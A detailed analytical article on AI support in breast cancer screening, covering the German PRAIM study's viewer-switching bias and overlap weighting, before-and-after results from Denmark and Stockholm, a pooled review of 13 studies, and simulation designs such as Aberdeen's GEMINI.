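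During the study, the researchers learned from feedback sessions that some radiologists, for practical reasons, read all the "normal" exams in Vara's viewer and then went back to their old software for the rest. Enlarging all four images at once helps radiologists examine something suspicious, but Vara's viewer could not do this for part of the study. Marks drawn in one viewer also did not display properly in another, and suspicious exams go to a consensus discussion, so it was easier to read them in the same program as colleagues who did not use Vara.

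This made the two groups hard to compare. By the published counts, 59% of the labelled exams were in the AI group, compared with 53% of the unlabelled ones. Nearly all the cancers were in unlabelled exams, so the control group received more than its share of cancers. Eisemann and colleagues calculate that even a difference in AI use of 61.7% versus 66.8% would make the detection rates differ by 13.6% if AI had no effect.

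The researchers had not expected this behaviour and had to change their analysis plan. After testing several methods on simulated data, they chose overlap weighting, which weights each exam based on how likely it was to be in the AI group. This likelihood, called the propensity score, depended on whether the exam had a "normal" label and on which radiologists read it. If exams of a certain kind had an 80% chance of being in the AI group, each one in that group counts as 0.2 of an exam, and each one in the control group counts as 0.8.

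Suppose a pair of radiologists reads 10,000 exams, and AI makes no difference to what they find. They use the AI viewer for 80% of the labelled exams and 50% of the others.

| | AI viewer | Old viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled exams (6,000, no cancers) | 4,800 | 1,200 |
| Unlabelled exams (4,000, 60 cancers) | 2,000, with 30 cancers | 2,000, with 30 cancers |
| Cancers per 1,000 exams, unweighted | 4.4 | 9.4 |
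| Labelled exams after weighting | 4,800 × 0.2 = 960 | 1,200 × 0.8 = 960 |
| Unlabelled exams after weighting | 2,000 × 0.5 = 1,000, with 15 cancers | 2,000 × 0.5 = 1,000, with 15 cancers |
| Cancers per 1,000 exams, weighted | 7.7 | 7.7 |

Without weights, AI appears to halve the detection rate. With weights, both groups contain the same mix of exams, and the false difference disappears.

The weights adjust for differences between radiologists in the same way. PRAIM had 547 reader sets, each a combination of two or three radiologists who read the same exams. A set that used the AI viewer for nearly every exam has almost no control exams for comparison, so its exams get very little weight. The adjusted results therefore mostly describe radiologists who used both viewers regularly.

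### Results before and after weighting

| Per 1,000 women | AI group, raw | Control group, raw | AI group, adjusted | Control group, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus discussions | 124.0 | 109.4 | 112.7 | 111.1 |
| Women recalled | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Biopsies | 10.9 | 9.9 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Cancers found | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| PPV of recall | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

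After adjustment, the AI group had 17.6% more cancers detected (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and a 2.5% lower recall rate (95% confidence interval 6.5% lower to 1.7% higher). Both results met the preset noninferiority margin of 10%.

The recall result depends heavily on the adjustment, because in the raw figures the AI group's recall rate was 16% higher. Viewer switching can't explain the higher rate, because it gave the AI group more of the exams that rarely lead to recall. Correcting for the label alone therefore widens the gap, to about 47 recalls per 1,000 with AI and 36 without. The reversal must come from the correction for who read the exams, which means the radiologists who used Vara most must have been ones who recalled many women anyway.

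That is plausible, since recall rates vary a lot between radiologists. The result also barely changed when the researchers corrected for each radiologist rather than each reader set (1.5% fewer recalls), or when they compared exams only within the same reader set and label. But the confidence interval accounts only for chance, not for mistakes in the adjustment, and such a large correction makes the recall finding less secure than one from a randomised trial. The detection result depends less on which radiologists read the exams. The same rough correction for the label alone gives 6.9 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.6 without, a somewhat larger gain than the published one.

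Radiologists may also have chosen between viewers for reasons that the weights do not account for. Someone who noticed an obvious mass in Vara's viewer could have switched to the old one to enlarge it, and that cancer would then count for the control group. Such switching might help explain why adjusted detection of grade 3 cancers, the most aggressive grade, was lower with AI (0.6 per 1,000, compared with 0.8). It's hard to see how the AI would cause that difference, but with so many subgroups, one such difference could easily be due to chance.

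If obvious cancers did move to the control group, the study underestimates the benefit of AI. However, the software rated 3.7% of unlabelled exams as highly suspicious in the AI group and 3.3% in the control group. The AI group may therefore have had slightly more cancers to find, which would make the study overestimate the benefit. Differences between sites could account for this gap, in which case the weights would already have removed most of it. To check for bias more generally, the researchers replaced AI use with a dummy intervention that should have had no effect. The average difference was 0.8%, close to the expected zero, but the interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a moderate bias could have gone unnoticed.

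Vara funded the study and helped design it, interpret the results and write the paper. Three authors are Vara employees with stock options. Researchers at the University of Lübeck ran the statistical analysis. The data and code are public, so others can check a result that depends heavily on the method.

More than half of the extra cancers were in situ. The adjusted rate of in situ cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while that of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that could be due to chance. As in the Swedish and Spanish trials, some of the extra cancers may therefore be ones that would never have harmed the woman.

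### From alert to diagnosis

The table follows the delayed prompt through the AI group.

| Stage | Exams | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| The software rated the exam highly suspicious | 3,959 | 1.5% of the AI group |
| A radiologist judged it normal and saw the alert | 2,233 | 56% |
| A radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 | 48% |
| The consensus discussion led to a recall | 541 | 50% |
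| The woman had cancer | 204 | 38% |

Nobody saw an alert in the other 1,726 exams that the software rated highly suspicious, mostly because the radiologists using Vara's viewer had already flagged those exams. Radiologists made about 370,000 readings in that viewer and saw an alert only about once every 165 readings. About one in 11 exams that produced an alert led to a cancer diagnosis, which is probably one reason radiologists took the alerts seriously.

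Radiologists accepted nearly half of the late warnings, even though this meant reversing a judgement they had just made. Consensus discussions led to recall for half of the exams with accepted warnings, compared with 36% of all exams discussed in the AI group. By then at least one radiologist had agreed that the exam was suspicious and could argue for that view, whereas in Stockholm, exams flagged only by AI went to consensus without such support and fewer than 5% led to recall. The German software was also more selective, which makes its warnings easier to believe.

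In one case, both readers at first missed a small invasive cancer in the right breast, where the tissue looked pulled out of shape but had no obvious lump. Both saw the alert and changed their judgement from normal to suspicious. An ultrasound and biopsy confirmed the cancer.

The alerts added at most 204 cancers, or 0.8 per 1,000 women. Eisemann and colleagues go too far in writing that all 204 "would have been missed otherwise". According to their description of the public dataset, an alert counts as accepted if any one reader accepted it. The other reader may have flagged the same exam without help, and one flag is enough for a consensus discussion. The adjusted difference between the groups was 1.0 per 1,000, so the alerts could explain most of it but probably not all. The rest could be chance, leftover bias, or radiologists looking harder at exams without a "normal" label.

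### The alerts that radiologists rejected

Radiologists rejected the alert in 1,156 exams and, in consensus discussions, cleared another 536 women after a reader had accepted the alert. Nobody has reported how many of these women had cancer. The researchers planned to find out after two to three years by counting interval cancers and cancers found at the next screening round. In Healthcare in Europe's *Mammography screening enhanced by AI*, study leader Alexander Katalinic also left the effect on women's health to future research. The three years ended in February 2026 for the last women screened, but the team does not appear to have published the results.

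By a rough estimate from Norwegian data, the 1,692 exams that radiologists or consensus discussions dismissed were probably followed by a few dozen interval cancers at most. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* tested a system that, like Vara's, has separate scores for clearing exams and for raising an alert. Of the interval cancers, 8.1% had been in the top 1% of scores at the previous screening. If the German women had interval cancers at the rate of MASAI's control group, the AI group would have about 460, and 8.1% of that is about 37. Accepted alerts would have caught some of those. The estimate could be too low, because the German threshold was slightly looser and the true rate of interval cancers may be higher.

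By that estimate, most rejections were right, at least in the short run. A high score often does not mean cancer, as Martiniussen and colleagues found when they reviewed high-scoring Norwegian exams from women who stayed free of cancer for years. The estimate leaves out slower cancers that would appear only at the next screening. These matter because radiologists could have found them two years earlier.

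The women with rejected alerts could also help show how often in situ cancers become dangerous. Of the 204 cancers diagnosed after an accepted alert, 61 were in situ, but doctors treated them, so nobody can tell which would have become dangerous. When a radiologist rejects an alert, a similar cancer may go untreated. If many of these women later develop invasive cancer, finding such cancers early was worthwhile, but if few do, more of the extra detections were probably harmless.

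The acceptance rate may not last. The data come from the radiologists' first months with the software, and Vara updated the AI models three times during the study.

### Does a "normal" label prevent recalls?

Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the label may have helped keep recalls down by making radiologists less likely to recall a healthy woman whose exam the software had called normal. This would be automation bias with a useful effect, much like the "beneficial bias" that MASAI's designers hoped for. The software also scored the control group's exams without showing the result, so the published counts can be used for a simple comparison of exams that received the label with exams that would have received it.

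| Exams the software rated normal | AI group (154,891) | Control group (107,164) |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus discussions | 8,032 (5.2%) | 5,454 (5.1%) |
| Women recalled | 1,905 (1.2%) | 1,162 (1.1%) |
| Biopsies | 82 (0.05%) | 86 (0.08%) |
| Cancers found | 20 (0.013%) | 25 (0.023%) |

These figures show no sign that the label prevented recalls. The recall rate was slightly higher in the AI group, where at least one reader could see the label.

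However, the figures are unadjusted, and the radiologists who used AI most seem to have recalled more women overall. Among exams without a label, the AI group's raw recall rate was 31% higher than the control group's (9.2% against 7.0%), or 24% higher excluding recalls that followed an accepted alert. Among exams labelled normal, it was only 13% higher. The label may therefore have prevented some recalls by these radiologists. But radiologists who switched viewers contributed mainly exams labelled normal to the AI group, so the percentages reflect different mixes of radiologists and can't establish whether the label reduced recalls.

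The cancer figures are more worrying. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers in exams labelled "normal", but would have found 36 if they had detected cancer in such exams as often as the control group did. One explanation is that some radiologists dismissed real cancers because of the label. Another is that radiologists who spotted something on a "normal" exam switched to the old viewer to report it, in which case the cancer would have been counted in the control group. With so few cases, the difference is also close to the limit of what chance could easily produce.

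If the "normal" label caused all 16 missing cancers, the loss would be 0.06 per 1,000 women, far less than the 0.8 per 1,000 that the alerts may have added. Radiologists also did not always defer to the label. In one exam labelled "normal", both readers used Vara's viewer and still flagged a mass that proved to be an invasive cancer. But these counts exclude cancers that both readers missed, so only the interval cancers can show how often a label was falsely reassuring. In the meantime, anyone could use the public data to repeat the weighting on labelled exams alone, which would at least make the comparison of recalls fairer.

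### Sixteen seconds for a "normal" exam

Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on exams labelled "normal", 30 seconds on exams with neither a label nor an alert, and 99 seconds on exams that the software rated highly suspicious. Some very long readings raised the means to 39 seconds for exams labelled "normal" and 67 seconds for all the others.

Reading times were nearly 50% shorter for exams labelled "normal", but PRAIM can't show how much of that difference the label caused, because the researchers could not time readings in the control group. Labelled exams are easier, so radiologists would probably have read them faster even without the label. In the Dutch eye-tracking experiment, radiologists spent less time on low-risk exams even without AI, and seeing the AI's ratings widened the gap.

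The "normal" tab may also have saved time by opening easy exams one after another. The 99 seconds are just as hard to interpret. An alert requires a second look, but these exams also have the most findings to examine and mark, with or without an alert. Hiding the label on a random sample of exams and comparing their reading times with the rest would show how much of the difference comes from the label.

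A faster reading may be no worse, since there may be little to see, but it raises the question of what the reading still achieves. In the AI group, radiologists made about 310,000 readings of labelled exams and recalled 1,905 women to find 20 cancers, or roughly 15,500 readings and 95 recalls per cancer.

Eisemann and colleagues therefore calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the exams labelled "normal" and those women had all received a normal result. The number of readings would have fallen by 56.7%. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls 15% lower. Vara's *PRAIM* presents this as a practical answer to the shortage of radiologists and reports that 40% of Germany's screening centres have Vara's AI. The German programme still requires two radiologists to read every exam.

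The comparison with the control group makes leaving exams labelled "normal" unread look better than it is, because the gain in detection comes from the exams that radiologists would still read. Leaving the labelled exams unread can only reduce the number of cancers found. The reduction would be 20 in the AI group, or perhaps 36 if radiologists find more cancers when they can't see the label.

The calculation also assumes that radiologists would treat the remaining exams as they did in the study. But they would find a cancer in about one exam in 70 instead of one in 160, and the prevalence effect suggests that this would make them recall women more readily. In Córdoba, where the AI strategy left low-risk exams unread, the overall recall rate rose instead of falling.

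## Routine use in Denmark and Stockholm: before and after AI

The Capital Region of Denmark and Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm each switched all exams to a new reading process on a set date. Radiologists could not choose which exams to read with AI, so the results avoid the viewer switching that complicated the German results. However, the only comparison group is women screened before the change.

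### One reader or two in the Danish Capital Region

The Danish region introduced Transpara on 18 November 2021. The region mainly wanted to reduce radiologists' work while keeping quality stable, according to a talk by the head of its screening programme (Vejborg, 2026, *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening in Capital Region*). One of 19 senior, full-time breast radiologists reads each low-scoring exam alone. Two radiologists independently read each of the remaining exams, with AI support. At first, "low" meant a score of 5 or less out of 10. On 3 May 2022 the region raised the limit to 7, so more exams had a single reader.

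This is triage with concurrent support, as in MASAI, but the region handles disagreement differently. It counts AI as the first reader of a low-scoring exam and the radiologist as the second. If the radiologist finds something suspicious, the two readers disagree and the exam goes to a consensus discussion or a third radiologist, according to the University of Copenhagen's *AI successfully helps detecting more breast cancers around Danish capital*. No score, however high, leads to recall by itself. RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload* shows the mammogram of a 67-year-old woman whose exam scored 10 because of calcium in an artery. Two radiologists judged the calcium harmless and did not recall her.

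In *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening* (2024), Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues compared screening of women aged 50 to 69 before and after the introduction of AI.

| | Before AI (October 2020 to 17 November 2021) | With AI (18 November 2021 to 17 October 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 60,751 | 58,246 |
| Readings per 1,000 women | 2,000 | 1,331 |
| Women recalled | 1,875 (3.09%) | 1,430 (2.46%) |
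| False positives | 1,452 (2.39%) | 950 (1.63%) |
| Cancers found | 423 (7.0 per 1,000) | 480 (8.2 per 1,000) |
| Invasive cancers found | 359 (5.9 per 1,000) | 382 (6.6 per 1,000) |
| PPV of recall | 22.6% | 33.6% |

The recall rate fell by 20.5% while cancer detection rose, and neither change is likely to be due to chance. About half of the extra cancers were in situ, and the increase in invasive cancers alone is small enough to be due to chance. Among invasive cancers of known size, the share no larger than 1 cm rose from 36.6% to 44.9%.

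Readings fell by 33.5% because 67% of exams were read once instead of twice. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* points out that whoever sets the triage threshold also determines how many readings are saved. Fewer recalls would save further time, since Vejborg estimates that the tests for one recalled woman take as much work as 30 to 50 readings. The region saved 669 readings per 1,000 women, and six fewer recalls would save work equal to roughly another 200 to 300.

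By the end of 2022, radiologists working alone had read 53,438 low-risk exams. They recalled 215 of the women (0.40%), 14 of whom had cancer. Vejborg reports that all 14 cancers were new or had changed since the woman's previous exam. The radiologists could see the earlier images but the software could not, so comparing images over time is one thing the remaining reader clearly added.

### An unusually high starting point

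The fall in recalls looks less impressive over a longer period. Denmark screens women in rounds of about two years, and RKKP's national quality report, *Dansk Kvalitetsdatabase for Mammografiscreening Årsrapport 2024* (2024), gives the region's recall rate as 2.2% in the fifth round and 2.5% in the sixth. The rate then rose to 3.09% in the year before AI. The 2.46% rate with AI was almost the same as the sixth-round rate without it.

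The results for false positives are slightly better. There were about 18 per 1,000 women in the sixth round, based on the quality report's counts. Lauritzen and colleagues found 24 per 1,000 in the year before AI and 16 with it. False positives therefore fell by about a third from the year before AI, but by only about a tenth from the sixth round. The one-tenth figure is approximate because the two sources count slightly different groups of women.

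The reason recalls had risen before AI is unclear. Around this time, the region was merging the breast radiology departments of two hospitals, which involved a move and building work. RKKP cites both the merger and the introduction of AI as reasons why invitations went out late. A merger can change who reads the exams and who takes part in consensus discussions. If it temporarily made radiologists more cautious, recalls would have fallen again without AI.

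Recall rates can also change this much for other reasons. In the neighbouring region of Zealand (Sjælland), the rate fell from 2.6% to 1.9% between two rounds, a larger drop than in the capital. RKKP doesn't attribute this drop to AI, though Zealand may still have used it. RKKP does note that interval cancers in the first year were rising there and that a larger share of the cancers found at screening had spread to the lymph nodes, and it suggests a possible link with the lower recall rate. In the capital, detection rose as recalls fell, which makes it less likely that radiologists there had simply become less careful.

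### Five more months for cancers to grow

A longer interval between screenings may explain the higher detection rate. Women screened with AI had waited a median of 993 days since their last screening, compared with 845 days for women screened before AI. Their cancers had almost five more months to grow, so radiologists should have found more of them even without AI.

Lauritzen's team checked this by comparing women with similar waits. Among those who had waited 2.33 to 2.66 years, detection was 6.4 per 1,000 before AI and 9.6 with it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But most women in the AI period had waited longer. Among those who had waited 2.66 to 3 years, detection was 6.6 per 1,000 before AI and 7.7 with it. So few women in the earlier period had waited that long that the true rate before AI could have been anywhere from about 1 to 12 per 1,000.

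Vejborg says that during the delays the region gave priority to women who had already had breast cancer. They made up the same share of the women screened in both periods, but could still have been more common among those with shorter waits in the AI period, which would raise detection in that group.

The quality report's yearly counts point more towards the wait than towards AI.

| Capital Region | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
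|---|---|---|---|
| Women invited within three months of the two-year target | 80% | 16% | 3% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.6 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| Women recalled | 2.7% | 3.0% | 2.4% |

The detection rates are calculated from the numbers of cancers and of women screened. AI use began in mid-November 2021, so nearly all of that year's exams had ordinary double reading. Yet the detection rate had already reached the level it kept in 2022. The yearly counts can't establish whether AI raised detection, because RKKP has not audited them and they include women in their seventies who have had breast cancer. But they do show that relying on a single "before" period can be misleading.

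The share of small cancers rose, which fits AI better than a longer wait between screenings, because a longer wait should make cancers larger. The best evidence that AI raised detection in Denmark is still a trial from outside Denmark, MASAI, which tested a similar arrangement and found 29% more cancers with AI. Because MASAI assigned women at random, the wait between screenings should have been about the same in both groups.

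The share of women in the region who got their result within ten working days fell from 66% in 2021 to 26% in 2022, despite the reduction in readings. The region screened 75,000 women in 2022, up from 51,500 the year before, so the time that AI saved may have gone into working through the backlog.

### Did interval cancers fall?

Lauritzen and colleagues followed women for at least 180 days, long enough to confirm the cancers that screening found but too short to count those it missed. A larger follow-up by Lauritzen and others covers 270,974 women, 156,151 of them screened with AI. Screening detected 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.5 before. The two-year interval cancer ratio, the share of cancers diagnosed between screenings rather than at them, fell from 30.3% to 26.7%, so sensitivity rose from 69.7% to 73.3%.

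The last two results are equivalent, because the ratio is the share of all cancers that screening did not find, or 100% minus the sensitivity. As in MASAI, it can fall just because screening finds more cancers.

The published figures suggest that the interval cancer ratio fell only because screening found more cancers, while the rate of interval cancers stayed the same. Before AI, screening found 6.5 cancers per 1,000 women and the ratio was 30.3%, which implies about 2.8 interval cancers per 1,000. With AI, the figures were 7.8 and 26.7%, which also implies about 2.8. This calculation assumes that the detection rates and the ratios describe the same women. A longer wait before screening could produce the same pattern.

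The result is still reassuring about having one radiologist instead of two read low-risk exams. Reading work fell by 36%, mostly because of this change, and interval cancers do not seem to have become more common, which was the region's goal. The abstract's stronger conclusion, that AI improves screening through earlier detection, needs evidence that the extra cancers would otherwise have caused harm.

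### Stockholm after the trial

At Capio Sankt Göran, the hospital that ran ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist and AI have read each screening exam since June 2023, according to Karolinska Institutet (2023). AuntMinnie's *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings* (2024) reports the first results from routine use, which Karin Dembrower presented at a radiology conference in December 2024.

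| | Two radiologists | One radiologist and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Exams flagged | 7.4% | 8.7% |
| Women recalled | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| Cancers found per 1,000, as reported | 4.8 | 5.5 |
| Cancers found and women screened | 93 of 16,217 | 154 of 26,629 |
| PPV of recall | 15.3% | 22.5% |

The reported rise in detection, from 4.8 to 5.5 per 1,000, conflicts with the counts in the row below it, which give 5.7 before AI and 5.8 with it. The share of flagged exams that led to a cancer diagnosis, 7.7% before and 6.7% after, implies the same rates as the counts. Even if the reported rates were correct, the difference between them could easily be due to chance with this many women. These results therefore give no good reason to think that switching to AI raised or lowered detection.

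The sources also differ on how much recalls fell. The rates in AuntMinnie's table amount to a fall of 11%, while Healthcare in Europe reports 26%, perhaps because Dembrower's team used different periods.

The before-and-after comparison in Stockholm is unusually well supported because the same hospital had already run a paired trial, ScreenTrustCAD. Based on that trial, AI and one radiologist were expected to flag 8.9% of exams and recall 2.8% of women, slightly fewer than two radiologists would recall. In routine use they flagged 8.7% and recalled 2.5%. Recalls may have fallen further than expected because, without a second radiologist, some exams now reach the consensus discussion flagged only by the AI. If so, some of the women who were not recalled after that discussion may have cancer. Dembrower expected results on interval cancers by June 2025 but does not appear to have published them.

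Total reading time fell by 36%, not by half, although removing one of two readers halves the number of first readings. If the figure includes consensus discussions, which became more common, each discussion would have to take about as long as seven readings to explain the difference. The remaining radiologists may also have read more slowly because they knew no colleague would read after them. Even so, women no longer had to wait in a queue, which had previously taken five or six weeks.

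### What else can change between "before" and "after"

Before-and-after studies include the women, radiologists and daily pressures that a trial might leave out, and they can run for years. They show reliably how a service performed once it had AI. We can credit AI with the difference only if we assume that nothing else important changed, but services often adopt software while reorganising other things.

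An Israeli study shows how before-and-after comparisons can mislead. In *Early Results of Using AI in Mammography Screening for Breast Cancer*, Sandler Rahat, Friehmann and colleagues (2025) report that detection rose from 6.2 per 1,000 in 2019 to 9.3 in 2021, the first year with AI. But about half of the unit's exams were diagnostic, not screening. Among women aged 50 to 74, the group that Israel invites to screening, detection on screening exams fell from 3.2 to 1.8 per 1,000, though the 2021 figure is based on only nine cancers. The unit's staff, record systems and exam labelling also changed during the study period, and nobody recorded whether radiologists looked at the AI output for a given exam.

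New equipment can change both what radiologists see and how well the software works. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* found considerable differences in performance between exams from Siemens, Philips and GE machines. A clinic that bought new machines and AI in the same year could not tell their effects apart.

Researchers could strengthen the Danish comparison by running the software on the exams from before AI, as the MASAI team is doing with its control group. They could then compare recalls among women with the same score and the same wait. Regions that have not started could introduce AI at one clinic after another, in random order, so that researchers could use the clinics still without it to detect any change that was happening anyway.

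### Why recalls fell here but not in Malmö or Córdoba

Denmark, MASAI and Córdoba all used Transpara, so the choice of product can't be the main reason why recalls went in different directions.

| | Recall rate without AI | Recall rate with AI | Exams with one human reader | What happens when only one radiologist is suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish Capital Region | 3.1% | 2.5% | 67% | Consensus discussion or third reader |
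| Sankt Göran, Stockholm | 2.8% | 2.5% | All | Consensus discussion |
| MASAI, Malmö | 1.9% | 2.1% | 92% | The reader can ask for a consensus discussion |
| AITIC, Córdoba | 4.8% | 5.5% | None (64% have no reader, the rest two) | The woman is recalled |

Recall rose in Córdoba even though it started with the highest rate, so the results do not fit a pattern in which AI lowers high recall rates and raises low ones. In Denmark, the rate before AI was high compared with earlier rounds in the same region, so some of the fall was probably a return to normal. The rise in MASAI was small enough to be chance.

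With fewer readers, fewer people can also raise a suspicion. When the Danish region raised its threshold in May 2022 and gave more exams a single reader, the recall rate fell from 2.72% to 2.29%. This is direct evidence that using fewer readers lowers recalls, though radiologists had also had six months to get used to the software. In MASAI, 92% of exams had one reader and recalls did not fall, so single reading is not enough by itself to lower them.

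Part of that difference may come from what happens when a radiologist reading alone suspects cancer. Danish radiologists recalled 0.40% of women with low-risk exams, while those in Malmö recalled 0.9% of women with scores of 1 to 7. Both groups found between 0.2 and 0.3 cancers per 1,000. Some of the Malmö recalls were for symptoms, but Denmark also requires a second person to look before a low-risk woman is recalled, which probably prevented some recalls there.

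Fewer recalls after low-risk exams could explain most of the fall in the Danish region's total. In the German control group, radiologists without AI recalled 1.1% of the women whose exams the software would have classified as normal. If the Danish recall rate for low-risk exams had also been 1.1% before AI, its fall to 0.40% would, by a rough calculation, account for about three-quarters of the region's total fall in recalls. Nobody has published the actual earlier rate, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

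The evidence is better for Stockholm, because the paired trial had already shown that consensus radiologists dismiss AI-only flags more often than flags from a single radiologist. Córdoba has no consensus step, so recalls rise if AI marks make either reader more willing to recall.

MASAI's instruction about the riskiest 1% of exams might also matter, since Denmark has no such rule, but nobody has tested its effect.

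### Other programmes

Elsewhere in Europe, clinics routinely use AI in nearly all the possible arrangements. Hungarian clinics use it for an extra reading and have published results on the additional cancers it finds. In Córdoba, it supports radiologists while they read. In the German centres that Eisemann and colleagues studied, it labels some exams "normal" and gives delayed prompts on others. Many Swedish regions have also started using AI, but Lund University gives no results for individual regions.

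The British programme has been more cautious. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a study that ran AI at 12 sites without letting it affect anyone's care. The current exams differed enough from the older ones that the researchers had to recalibrate the software's threshold. If a service had gone live with the original threshold, the number of flags would have changed for reasons unrelated to how radiologists respond to AI.

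## Comparing the arrangements: pooled studies, simulations and the fate of AI-only flags

Denmark, Stockholm, Malmö and Córdoba differ in too many ways for comparisons between them to show how much AI's place in the workflow matters. Some researchers therefore pool many studies, hoping that local differences average out. Others simulate several arrangements on one set of exams, so that only the arrangement changes.

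### Thirteen studies and a million exams

Sossavi and colleagues pooled 13 studies with about 1.03 million exams. For each study they divided the detection rate with AI by the rate without it, did the same for recall rates, and averaged the ratios across studies. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The last column of the table, I², estimates how much of the variation between studies is not due to chance.

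| Place of AI | Studies | Cancer detection ratio | Recall ratio | I² for recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All arrangements | 13 | 1.01 (0.96–1.07) | 1.00 (0.88–1.15) | About 99% |
| Triage | 5 | 1.02 (0.98–1.07) | 0.89 (0.82–0.96) | About 87% |
| Reader replacement | 6 | 0.98 (0.92–1.05) | 1.12 (0.90–1.39) | Over 99% |
| Concurrent support | 2 | 1.31 (0.90–1.91) | 0.97 (0.72–1.31) | Not given |

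Recall results vary so much between studies that the average in the top row, which seems to show that AI makes no difference, probably doesn't describe any particular programme. The 11% fall in recalls with triage is the only result in the table whose confidence interval excludes 1.

That fall comes entirely from simulations. In four of the five triage studies, researchers applied AI scores to exams that radiologists had already read, and recalls fell by 8% to 22%. In the fifth, MASAI, the only one in live practice, the recall rate rose by 5% in the first analysis. A simulation removes any recalls that came from the low-risk exams the software clears and leaves the radiologists' other decisions unchanged, so a fall is almost automatic. The AITIC trial in Córdoba, published too late for the review, also left low-risk exams unread, but its radiologists read the remaining exams with AI support,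 and the recall rate rose by 15%.

### Why recalls vary so much when AI replaces a reader

Sossavi and colleagues write that recalls ranged from 20% fewer to 90% more when AI acted as an independent reader. But the counts they list for each study range from 7% fewer to 90% more, and falls of about 20% appear only among the triage simulations.

The 90% comes from a German simulation by Heywang-Köbrunner and colleagues. They counted a woman as recalled if either the AI or one radiologist flagged her exam, with no consensus discussion, and "recalls" rose from 13.4% to 25.4%. The review attributes these high rates to the local population, which included many women with dense breasts or lumps that made recall compulsory. However, 13.4% is close to the 11% of exams that went to consensus without AI in the PRAIM study, and far above the 3.8% that led to recall there, so the simulation may mostly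 have counted flags rather than recalls. A simple average of the six ratios (on a logarithmic scale) reproduces the published 1.12, but without this study the average falls to 1.01.

The missing consensus step doesn't raise recalls by itself, though. In a Turkish simulation by Seker and colleagues, the same either-one rule led to slightly fewer recalls than double reading (6.1% against 6.3%). But they chose the software's threshold after seeing how it performed on those exams, which a clinic can't do for exams it hasn't read yet.

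In a Danish simulation by Elhakim and colleagues, a small change in the AI threshold determined whether the main drawback was extra recalls or missed cancers. They tested Transpara at two thresholds on the same 257,671 exams. At 9.57 out of 10, recalls rose by 25% and detection fell from 5.7 to 5.5 cancers per 1,000. At 9.71, recalls stayed the same but detection fell to 5.1.

The threshold also affects how often the AI and the radiologist disagree, and every disagreement needs another human decision. In an Australian simulation by Marinovich and colleagues, replacing the second reader with AI sent 15 more exams in every 100 to arbitration, about four times as many as before. A stricter threshold reduced the increase to 5 in every 100. The review's table gives 21% fewer consensus discussions for the Stockholm trial, but the trial's own counts show 21% more. Sossavi and colleagues warn that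 replacing a reader may just move the work to arbitration. The Australian results don't quite support that, because each extra arbitration would have to take nearly seven times as long as a reading to cancel the saving. But arbitration usually needs senior staff, who may be the hardest to find.

### Cancers that a simulation can't find

In most simulations of reader replacement, researchers substitute the AI's judgement for the second radiologist's. If the AI and the first radiologist disagree, the researchers use the real arbitrator's decision. But when both radiologists had cleared the exam, there was no arbitration, so the researchers use the second radiologist's opinion, which was "normal". They therefore treat every AI-only flag as dismissed. In the Stockholm trial, the consensus radiologists dismissed 95% of such flags, and 19 of the few women they recalled had cancer.

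This kind of simulation can lose the cancers that only the second radiologist flagged but can't gain any. Nobody further examined women flagged only by the AI at the time, so even if the researchers assumed that someone would act on those flags, they could at best credit the AI with cancers that came to light later.

The 13 studies largely fit this pattern. Radiologists used AI in live practice in four of them, and all four found more cancers with it. Of the nine simulations, six found fewer, one found the same number and two found more. The pooled detection ratio of 1.01 averages these two groups, so it probably understates what AI adds when people can act on its flags. It is unclear by how much, because two of the four live studies compared women screened before AI was introduced with different women screened afterwards.

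Oberije, Currie and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*, simulated AI as the second reader on 306,839 exams from three English centres, with a human second reader whenever the AI disagreed with the first. Readings fell by 42.5%, recalls fell from 4.4% to 4.1%, and cancer detection fell from 8.1 to 8.0 per 1,000. Because this design could only lower detection, the team also checked how many interval cancers the AI had flagged at the previous screening. The AI had flagged 41%, or about 0.5 per 1,000 women screened. An extra reading would catch fewer than that, because reviewers would dismiss some of the flags.

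Simulations can also show large gains when the software recalls women by itself. Sossavi and colleagues cite one by Fisches and colleagues, on nearly 1.9 million exams, in which detection rose by 8.3% and workload fell by 84%. Automatic recall removes the step at which the Stockholm radiologists rejected most of the AI's suggestions.

### One live arrangement in Aberdeen and 16 on paper

The GEMINI study in Aberdeen, by de Vries and colleagues, combined live use of AI with simulation. It covered 10,889 women screened between February and October 2023. Two people read every exam without AI, and a third settled disagreements. The software, Mia, analysed the same exams in the background. In the live part, senior readers reviewed an exam again if Mia had flagged a woman whom the first readers had not recalled. The researchers then used the stored AI results to simulate 16 other workflows, some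 of which included the results of these live reviews.

In the primary workflow, which was chosen in advance, the AI replaces the second reader only when it agrees with the first reader that the exam is normal. Exams that the AI flagged but that did not lead to recall get an extra reading.

| Change from ordinary double reading | Recalls | Cancers found | Human readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated: no second reader if the AI and first reader both see nothing | −12.2% | None lost | −37% |
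| Live: extra reading of AI flags | +11.3% | +11 | +6% |
| Primary workflow: both together | −0.8% | +11 (10.4%) | −31% |

The recall rate stays level because the extra reading added 55 recalls, while removing some second readings would have prevented about 59, none of them of a woman with a known cancer. The extra reading did take place, and the 11 women received a diagnosis, but the second readers still did all their readings, so the 59 women still came back for tests.

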